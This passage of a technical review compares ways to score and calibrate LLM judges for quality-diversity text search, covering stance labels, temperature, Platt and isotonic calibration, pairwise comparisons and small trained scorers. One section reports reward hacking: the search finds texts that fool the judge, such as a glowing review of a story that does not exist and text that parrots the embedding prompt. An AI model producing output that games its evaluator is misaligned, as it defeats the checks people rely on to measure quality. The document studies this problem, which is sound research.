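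Three labels can't confirm the finer steps along the axis. Shuffling the texts among cells 11 to 19, which all count as one category, would leave every agreement rate unchanged. Most of the 20 cells also contributed few or no texts. To test whether the texts in cell 16 are more positive than those in cell 15, readers would have to compare them directly.

The neutral label also covers texts with very different problems. One text in cell 13 only asks what people think about eating vegetables and invites them to comment. It contains no opinion, but both readers called it neutral, a label they might also have given a mild endorsement. The judge gave it a fitness of 0.977, so that score would not have kept it out of the archive.

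### Fitness above 0.995

In Bradley and colleagues' study, readers' quality ratings stopped rising with fitness above 0.995. The ratings are somewhat subjective. Two readers of the same text differed by 0.9 points on average, and by two or three points in about a fifth of cases. This makes small differences in quality hard to detect, but some of the texts with the highest fitness are plainly bad.

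Many of the worst texts come from runs that started without hand-written examples. In one, the search was meant to find stories about a spy and a politician, but several elites are short reviews of a story that doesn't exist. One review includes the line "the story is well written and has a lot of suspense". The judge gave it a fitness of 0.995, and both readers gave it a 1. The fitness question asks whether the text contains a high-quality story, and the judge seems to have treated the review's praise as evidence that it does.

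Seventeen texts from the study with a fitness of at least 0.995 have an average rating of 2.3, below the study's overall average of 3.18. The nine from runs without hand-written examples average 1.4, and the other eight average 3.3. Very high fitness therefore doesn't generally indicate bad writing, but texts can still reach it when the search has moved away from the kind of text that people want.

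Bradley and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the search finds texts that score high but lack the quality the scores are supposed to measure. Reward hacking may not show in the QD score. Runs with and without hand-written examples had similar QD scores when the judge rated and categorized the texts. When readers did this instead, the runs with examples averaged 0.77 out of 1, and those without averaged 0.38.

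The comparison with an embedding model shows that a cruder fitness score is even easier to exploit. In those four runs, fitness was the similarity between a text and the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The search found texts that repeat the phrase, such as "You are an opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", which had a fitness of 0.937 but a reader rating of 1. Among the five texts sampled from that run, the higher a text's fitness, the lower readers rated it.

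| Way of producing new texts | Hand-written examples at the start | Rating with embedding model | Rating with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Default | No | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Replacing one example at a time | Yes | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacing one example at a time | No | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The judge's texts received higher ratings in all four comparisons, but the judge's advantage on stance was smaller. Readers agreed with 31 of the judge's 40 labels and 27 of the embedding model's 40. In the two comparisons that replaced one example at a time, the embedding model agreed with readers more often. The embedding model's main weakness was its fitness score, which was higher for texts that named the topic, whether or not they expressed an opinion about it.

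## Repairing the score or replacing it

To improve QDAIF's stance scores, one can keep the two-label question and correct its known weaknesses, or ask the judge a different question.

### Asking the same question in several ways

Licht and colleagues give an example of how much a prompt's layout can matter. A judge had to choose which of two texts showed more of some quality by answering "1" or "2". They tried four arrangements of the pair, changing the order of the texts, the number attached to each, or both. The judge's probability of choosing the same text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651, an average of 0.688.

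Averaging the log-odds instead would give 0.84, because 0.996 is much farther from the middle on that scale. As stance scores, these averages would fall in different custom cells, 10 and 11. Averaging the log-odds is better if each arrangement adds a constant to them that another arrangement cancels. Averaging the probabilities limits the effect of a strange answer from one arrangement.

QDAIF's sentiment question could use the same method. Half the prompts would ask for "A" if the opinion is positive and "B" if it is negative, and the other half would reverse the letters. A preference for one letter would then cancel out, so there would be no need to estimate it from a content-free input.

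Averaging scores across different wordings can correct the order of two texts, because a change of wording may shift one text's score more than the other's. However, it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Worked examples in the judge's prompt

The judge's prompt can also include texts that someone has already labelled. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* tested prompts with two, four and eight such examples, but each prompt guided a separate search, so the results can't show whether the examples improve the judge.

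Licht and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they scored the same texts with and without examples. They used three collections of American political texts:

- 334 answers to a survey question about immigration, scored for fear, anxiety or worry.
- 935 advertisements from the 2008 Senate elections, scored for negativity towards the candidates.
- 3,499 statements from hearings in the House of Representatives, scored for grandstanding, meaning that the speaker takes positions or attacks someone instead of seeking information.

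People had compared these texts in pairs, and a statistical model turned their choices into a position for each text. Licht and colleagues tested five open models against these positions on 100 texts from each collection. They report rank correlation, which measures whether a model puts the texts in the right order, and root-mean-square error, which measures how far it places them from their right positions on a scale from 0 to 1.

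Adding five randomly chosen examples to the judge's prompt usually improved its ranking. When Qwen2.5-7B rated the immigration answers, its rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.81 and its error fell from 0.40 to 0.26. But the error grew in about half of the comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on grandstanding, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.61, while the error more than doubled, from 0.16 to 0.39. Anyone who adds examples should therefore expect to set the cell edges again.

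In that study, the models rated texts from 1 to 9, so an example could show how strong a text was. In QDAIF's two-label prompt, an example can only be labelled "positive" or "negative". Labelling a mild endorsement "positive" may clarify the question, but it might also make the judge more certain that mild endorsements are positive and push their scores further towards the enthusiastic end.

### Fitting a curve to human ratings

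A program can also keep the prompt unchanged and learn from human ratings how to convert the judge's scores. Suppose people rate eight texts from −5 (disgust) to +5 (enthusiasm), and the program converts the ratings to positions from 0 to 1. The table shows invented data for a judge that is overconfident and leans towards "positive", and the results of three corrections.

| Text | Log-odds *z* | Stance score | Human position | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
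|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | −3 | 0.047 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| C | −1 | 0.269 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| D | 1 | 0.731 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| E | 2 | 0.881 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| F | 3 | 0.953 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| G | 5 | 0.993 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| H | 5 | 0.993 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
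| Average error | | 0.27 | | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

**Temperature scaling** needs a value for *T*, the number that divides all log-odds. To find it, the program tries different values and computes a loss for each text. If *u* is the human position and *s*′ the corrected score, the loss is

$$-u\ln s' - (1-u)\ln(1-s').$$

The average loss is 0.97 for *T* = 1 (no correction), 0.67 for *T* = 2, 0.61 for *T* = 4 and 0.63 for *T* = 8. The best value is very close to 4. This correction moves extreme scores towards 0.5, but a text with log-odds of 0 stays at 0.5, so the judge's bias towards "positive" remains.

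**Platt scaling**, or logistic scaling, adds a second number to remove the lean:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

Minimising the same loss gives *a* = 0.316 and *b* = −0.626, which is the same as subtracting about 2 from the log-odds and then dividing by about 3.2. The average loss falls to 0.58, and text F, which the raters found neutral, moves from 0.953 to 0.58.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower position. The program sorts the texts by score and starts from their human positions. G and H have the same score, so both get their average position, 0.80. C has a lower score than D but a higher position, so both get their average, 0.35. The remaining positions already rise with the score, so they stay the same.

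The low error of isotonic regression in the table comes partly from following individual ratings closely, and the method might do worse on new texts. It also creates ties. C and D had different scores before the correction but have the same score after it, and any new text that scored between them would get that score too. Temperature and Platt scaling create no ties, as long as *a* is above 0 and the program doesn't round the results. None of the three methods can separate G from H, although the raters placed them four points apart.

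The methods also differ in how many ratings they need. Suppose again that ratings of texts with the same stance score have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the rated texts are spread out like those in the table and the curve has the right shape, roughly 100 to 150 ratings would locate a temperature or Platt curve to within 0.05, the width of a uniform cell, with 95% confidence. Isotonic regression has no fixed shape, so it would need about 60 ratings near each score for the same precision there, or about 1,200 for 20 cells, although pooling neighbouring texts reduces this somewhat.

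The human ratings must measure intensity, not just which label is correct. The fitted curve then defines the cells in terms of those ratings, but applying it is equivalent to moving the cell edges, so it can't correct the order of C and D.

### Linear and flexible corrections

In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) compared two correction methods to test how much a more flexible curve gains from more data. The first, a Bayesian linear correction, multiplies each score by a slope and adds a constant. It starts with a weak prior centered on no correction and updates it as ratings come in. The second, a flow model, uses a small neural network to move each score gradually to its corrected value.

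The reference scores were GPT-4's ratings of answers, from 1 to 5. Morandi simulated the biased judge by compressing and lowering these ratings, then adding a curved distortion, a bonus for some long answers, and random noise. The results are for 200 answers that were not used to fit either method. The last column gives the difference between the distributions of corrected and reference scores, where 0 is a perfect match.

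| Correction | Rated examples | Average error | Linear correlation | Difference in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The linear correction did not improve with 1,400 more examples, because a straight line has only a slope and an intercept, and 100 examples were enough to estimate both. The remaining error came from noise and from the curved distortion, which a straight line cannot correct. Morandi built that curve into the judge, so the flow's advantage with 1,500 examples is partly a result of the design.

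Morandi recommends the linear method for small samples because it matched the reference distribution better than the flow did with 100 examples, but this evidence is weak. The linear method's difference in distribution of 0.031 in the table came from an unusually favorable draw of the data. When he repeated the correction with 50 random draws, the difference with 100 examples averaged 0.060, about the same as the flow's 0.058 in its only run.

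The flow can't reorder texts either. Two scores moving along a line under the same rule can't pass each other, because they would have to meet first and would then move together. The flow therefore maps old scores to new ones along an increasing curve, apart from small random variations in the implementation. The linear correlation rose because the flow straightened the relationship between the scores.

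### Matching the distribution of human ratings

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use a method that doesn't need to know which rating belongs to which text. Quantile matching converts a judge's score to the human rating with the same rank in its own distribution. If 30% of the judge's scores are at or below a text's score, the text gets the rating that 30% of human ratings are at or below. With *F_J* and *F_H* for these cumulative shares, the corrected score is

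$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big).$$

For texts A to H, this gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0. C gets 0.3 and D gets 0.4, the reverse of the raters' order, because the method uses only the two lists of values. Shuffling the human ratings among the texts would not change the result. In that case, isotonic regression would flatten much of the curve, so the user could see that the scores and ratings were unrelated.

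Quantile edges give every cell an equal share of the texts, whereas quantile matching gives each range of the scale about the share that human raters gave it. Quantile matching suits an archive better, but it works only for texts like those in the rated sample. If the search later produces more complaints, the program should keep the original curve, because recalculating *F_J* would spread the complaints over the whole scale.

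Subasic and colleagues compared 17 corrections on five collections of rated answers. Their version, which updates the curve after each new rating, ranked first overall and reduced the judges' median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Correction left the typical rank correlation with human ratings unchanged at 0.494. Stopping after 100 ratings left the error about 9% above the lowest point of the same run, compared with about 5% to 6% after 200.

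No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own scoring criteria. Subasic and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a separate curve for each quality. For QDAIF, this would mean separate ratings for sentiment, genre and ending.

Another version of the method converts each possible rating before averaging by probability, which can separate tied texts. Suppose a judge puts all its probability on 3 for one text and splits it equally between 1 and 5 for another, so both average 3. If the curve leaves 1 and 5 unchanged but turns 3 into 2, the corrected averages are 2 for the first text and 3 for the second. This can't help a two-label score, which has only the ends of the scale to convert.

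### Ratings from 1 to 9

A judge that gives ratings from 1 to 9 can place a neutral text at 5 without choosing a side. Licht and colleagues capped the scale at 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. They averaged the ratings, weighting each by its token probability, which usually gave better results than taking the most probable rating.

The token probabilities also help distinguish neutral from conflicted texts. If the judge assigns all its probability to 5, the standard deviation is 0. If it splits the probability equally between 2 and 8, the average is also 5, but the standard deviation is 3. A program could store the standard deviation and use it to flag conflicted texts or give them a separate part of the archive.

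Commercial models can be awkward to use this way. GPT-4o's top 20 tokens typically lacked at least one of the nine ratings for more than 90% of texts. The missing ratings probably barely affected the averages, because GPT-4o's rank correlation on the advertisements was 0.92, matching the best open model.

### Pairwise comparisons

Asking which of two texts is more positive addresses intensity directly. "Vegetables are fine" is as clearly positive as a rapturous text, but it should lose a comparison with one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into positions. If texts *i* and *j* have positions *zᵢ* and *zⱼ*, the probability that *i* wins is

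$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_i-z_j)}}.$$

The program finds the positions that best explain all the choices. For example, a text that beats an opponent 73% of the time should be about 1 unit above it. The fit depends only on differences between positions, so the scale has no natural zero and someone has to choose which position counts as neutral. A text that wins or loses every comparison would move outward without limit unless the program penalises extreme positions.

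The table shows Licht and colleagues' results for several methods, with the rank correlation first and the error second. DeBERTa is a small model that they trained on human comparisons.

| Method | Immigration fear | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, pairs, 5 examples | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 1–9, no examples | 0.81 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.13 | 0.60 / 0.21 |
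| Qwen2.5-72B, 1–9, 5 examples | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, pairs, no examples | 0.74 / 0.18 | 0.83 / 0.19 | 0.54 / 0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 1–9, no examples | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.89 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.26 |
| DeBERTa, 500 training pairs | 0.79 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 training pairs | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.22 |

Licht and colleagues conclude that averaged ratings are at least as good as pairwise comparisons and much cheaper. The table supports this for the order of texts, but pairwise comparisons often estimated the texts' positions better, and they reduced Llama-3.3-70B's error in all three collections. Part of this advantage may arise because the reference positions also came from a Bradley-Terry model.

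The reference is also imperfect. Experts had directly rated the texts in two of the collections, and their ratings correlated with the reference at 0.77 for immigration fear and 0.85 for advertisements. Licht and colleagues selected 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen2.5-72B and the reference ordered differently, and had four people judge them without knowing which order came from which source. By majority vote, the four agreed with the model on 41 pairs and with the reference on one, and the other 18 had no winner. Two of the four had co-written the paper, but the result suggests that some of the models' apparent errors come from the human data.

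The number of judge calls is a bigger obstacle in a search. The three collections contain between 10 and 19 human comparisons for each text. Running that many with a judge, in four arrangements each, would take about 40 to 80 calls per text. A search could reduce this by choosing 19 reference texts in advance, one for each edge between cells. It could then place a new text with about five comparisons, or 20 calls, by starting at the middle edge and halving the range each time. A mistake in the first comparison would put the text in the wrong half of the archive, so it might be worth using more than one reference text there.

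A program could also use pairwise comparisons only for texts with nearly equal scores, since Landesberg found that GPT-5 could often pick the better of two answers it had rated equally.

### Why a high rank correlation can hide wrong cells

On the advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B ordered the texts almost as well as Qwen2.5-72B, but its error without examples was more than twice as large. It gave most advertisements a rating of 1 or 8, which become 0 and 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging hardly changed these scores, because the model put nearly all its probability on a single rating. With five examples in the prompt, the rank correlation was 0.90, but the averaged scores were still bunched around 0.0, 0.9 and 1.0.

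A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge divides texts into *k* groups of equal size, puts every text in the right group and gives all texts in a group the same score. With many texts, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{k^2}}.$$

Three groups give 0.94 and two give 0.87, which is as high as any prompted model reached on immigration fear. In an archive of 20 cells, the judge with two groups could fill only two, however long the search ran.

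Rank correlation is also unaffected by stretching or compression of the scale. If five texts belong at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 but score 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.96, the correlation is 1, yet the uniform layout puts the first four in cell 18. A fitted curve could correct this because the five scores still differ, but it could not correct the scores of the two-group judge.

The position error is easier to relate to an archive. An error of 0.13 is between two and three uniform cells, and 0.29 is nearly six. This error, the number of distinct scores and the number of rated texts in each cell are worth checking along with the rank correlation before using a judge.

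### Small fine-tuned scorers

With enough human comparisons, one can train a small model to produce the positions directly. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, which is tiny next to a 70-billion-parameter judge, to give the winner of each comparison a higher score than the loser. If these scores are *r_w* and *r_l*, the loss is

$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}\right).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the winner is 1 unit ahead and 1.31 if it is 1 unit behind. After training, the model scores each text on its own, so the search doesn't need any comparisons.

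With 2,000 training pairs, DeBERTa ordered the immigration answers and the hearing statements better than any prompted model. On grandstanding, 500 pairs were enough to match the best prompted model. Training on numerical positions required more data than training on pairs. If the training pairs include enough relevant texts, such a scorer can learn to correct an ordering error, such as a judge's tendency to score shame about not eating vegetables as dislike of vegetables.

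A small trained judge takes little compute to run. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters to check whether an answer matches a reference answer. It was about as accurate as judges up to 70 times larger and took about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor. Another language model labelled the roughly one million training examples, and human annotators agreed with 97.5% of a sample of those labels.

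Labels from a model are less suitable for stance than for correctness, which is usually clear-cut. A scorer trained on the QDAIF judge's "positive" and "negative" labels would learn to confuse how clear a stance is with how strong it is, as the judge does. It would need comparisons of intensity made by people, or by a judge that people had checked.

The training pairs may contain few texts like those in the archive's rarest positions, where a scorer's mistakes would be concentrated, just as a judge's are. Having people compare some elites during the run and then retraining the scorer would help, but it would also move texts already in the archive.

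### Discrete labels

An archive can use categories instead of a continuous axis. For QDAIF's poetry task, Bradley and colleagues had GPT-4 assign each poem one of five genres, such as haiku or ballad, and one of five tones, such as happy or dark. The archive had a cell for each of the 25 combinations, and each cell kept the poem that GPT-4 rated highest on a scale from 1 to 10. After 200 iterations, QDAIF had a QD score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance.

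*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) sorts mathematics problems for training a model into labelled cells. A language model reasons about the setting of each problem and then assigns it a category, such as professional or recreational. Each cell keeps the problem from which the model being trained can learn most, which is one it solves about half the time. The program can also choose a category whose problem is weak and have a good problem from another category rewritten to fit it. Bradley and colleagues added similar guidance to their poetry search after the ordinary version left some cells empty, including some for limericks.

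For the vegetable opinions, the labels could be "strongly negative", "mildly negative", "neutral", "mixed", "mildly positive", "strongly positive" and "no opinion about vegetables". Texts that now all score near 0.5 would go into separate cells. The judge would not need to return probabilities and could reason before answering, because the program would use only the final label.

Storing only a label for each text would lose any difference within that label. All strongly positive texts would compete for one cell, and a text on the border between mild and strong would get one label with no record of how close it was to the other. A small change in wording could move it by a whole category. Adding labels would make the cells narrower, but at some point neither judges nor readers could apply them consistently. MAP-Elites also treats the labels as unrelated names, so a user who wants "mildly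 positive" to lie between "neutral" and "strongly positive" has to specify that order separately.

### Archives that admit new texts by comparison

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) uses an archive without cells. Its search recommends items such as companies to buy or papers to read, each with a written reason. For each new recommendation, an embedding model finds the three most similar ones in the archive. If a judge decides that the new one is novel compared with them, it enters the archive. Otherwise, the judge compares it with its nearest neighbour, without knowing which is new, and the search keeps the better one.

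Such an archive can't separate two nearly identical texts because a boundary falls between them, or make unrelated texts compete because of a misplaced score. However, the number of texts it keeps depends on the material and on how readily the judge labels a text novel. After 1,000 evaluations, the full method's average archive size ranged from 54 recommendations for one marketing task to 789 for one set of research papers. Each run of the methods tested cost about $13 to $62, or roughly 1 to 6 cents per candidate.

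The lack of an axis is a serious drawback when the goal is a range of opinion. A hundred complaints about a hundred different vegetables could all count as novel, and the search would have no way to detect that favourable opinions were missing. Instructing the judge to consider only attitude would help, but the embedding model still selects the neighbours. It might place "I love carrots" near "I hate carrots" because they share a topic, and miss an earlier text that expresses the same love for peas. The archive would then contain both the peas and carrots texts, though they take the same position.

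Comparing runs is also harder without a fixed grid. When Ishida and colleagues repeated one of their company searches with a different embedding model, the measured diversity rose from 0.32 to 0.52, mainly because the new model spreads texts out more. They note that such figures are comparable only within one embedding model. A user could still score the finished archive for stance to find gaps. Errors in those scores would affect the check but no longer affect which texts the search keeps.

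### Errors and costs by method

The compute figures are for placing one new text and exclude the separate fitness call unless stated otherwise. Ratings and training pairs need to be collected only once for each judge, prompt and topic.

| Method | Error it removes | Error it leaves | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several wordings and label orders | Effects of layout and wording | Mistakes the judge makes every time | One judge call per version |
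| Worked examples in the prompt | Some wrong orderings | Wrong positions, which may get worse | One longer call |
| Temperature scaling | Overconfidence that is the same everywhere | Lean towards a label, wrong order, ties | One call, after about 100 ratings |
| Platt or linear correction | Overconfidence and a constant lean | Curved distortions, wrong order, ties | One call, after 100 to 150 ratings |
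| Isotonic regression | Any distortion that keeps the order | Wrong order, old ties and new ones | One call, after up to about 1,200 ratings |
| Flow model | Curved distortions | Wrong order, ties | One call and a few milliseconds, after 1,000 or more ratings |
| Quantile matching | A distribution unlike that of human ratings | Wrong order, without any warning of it | One call, after 100 to 200 ratings |
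| Averaged rating from 1 to 9 | The forced choice between two labels | Bunching when the judge is certain | One call |
| Pairwise comparisons | Confusion of clarity with strength | Wrong choices between similar texts | About 20 calls with reference texts, 40 to 80 without |
| Small fine-tuned scorer | Ordering errors that the training pairs cover | Errors on unfamiliar texts | A fraction of a second on a laptop, after 500 to 2,000 pairs |
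| Discrete labels | Dependence on probabilities and edges | Lost differences within a label | One call, longer with reasoning |
| Novelty check | Dependence on a stance score | Gaps in the range of opinion | One or two calls and an embedding; 1 to 6 cents in *QD-Rec*, including writing and scoring |
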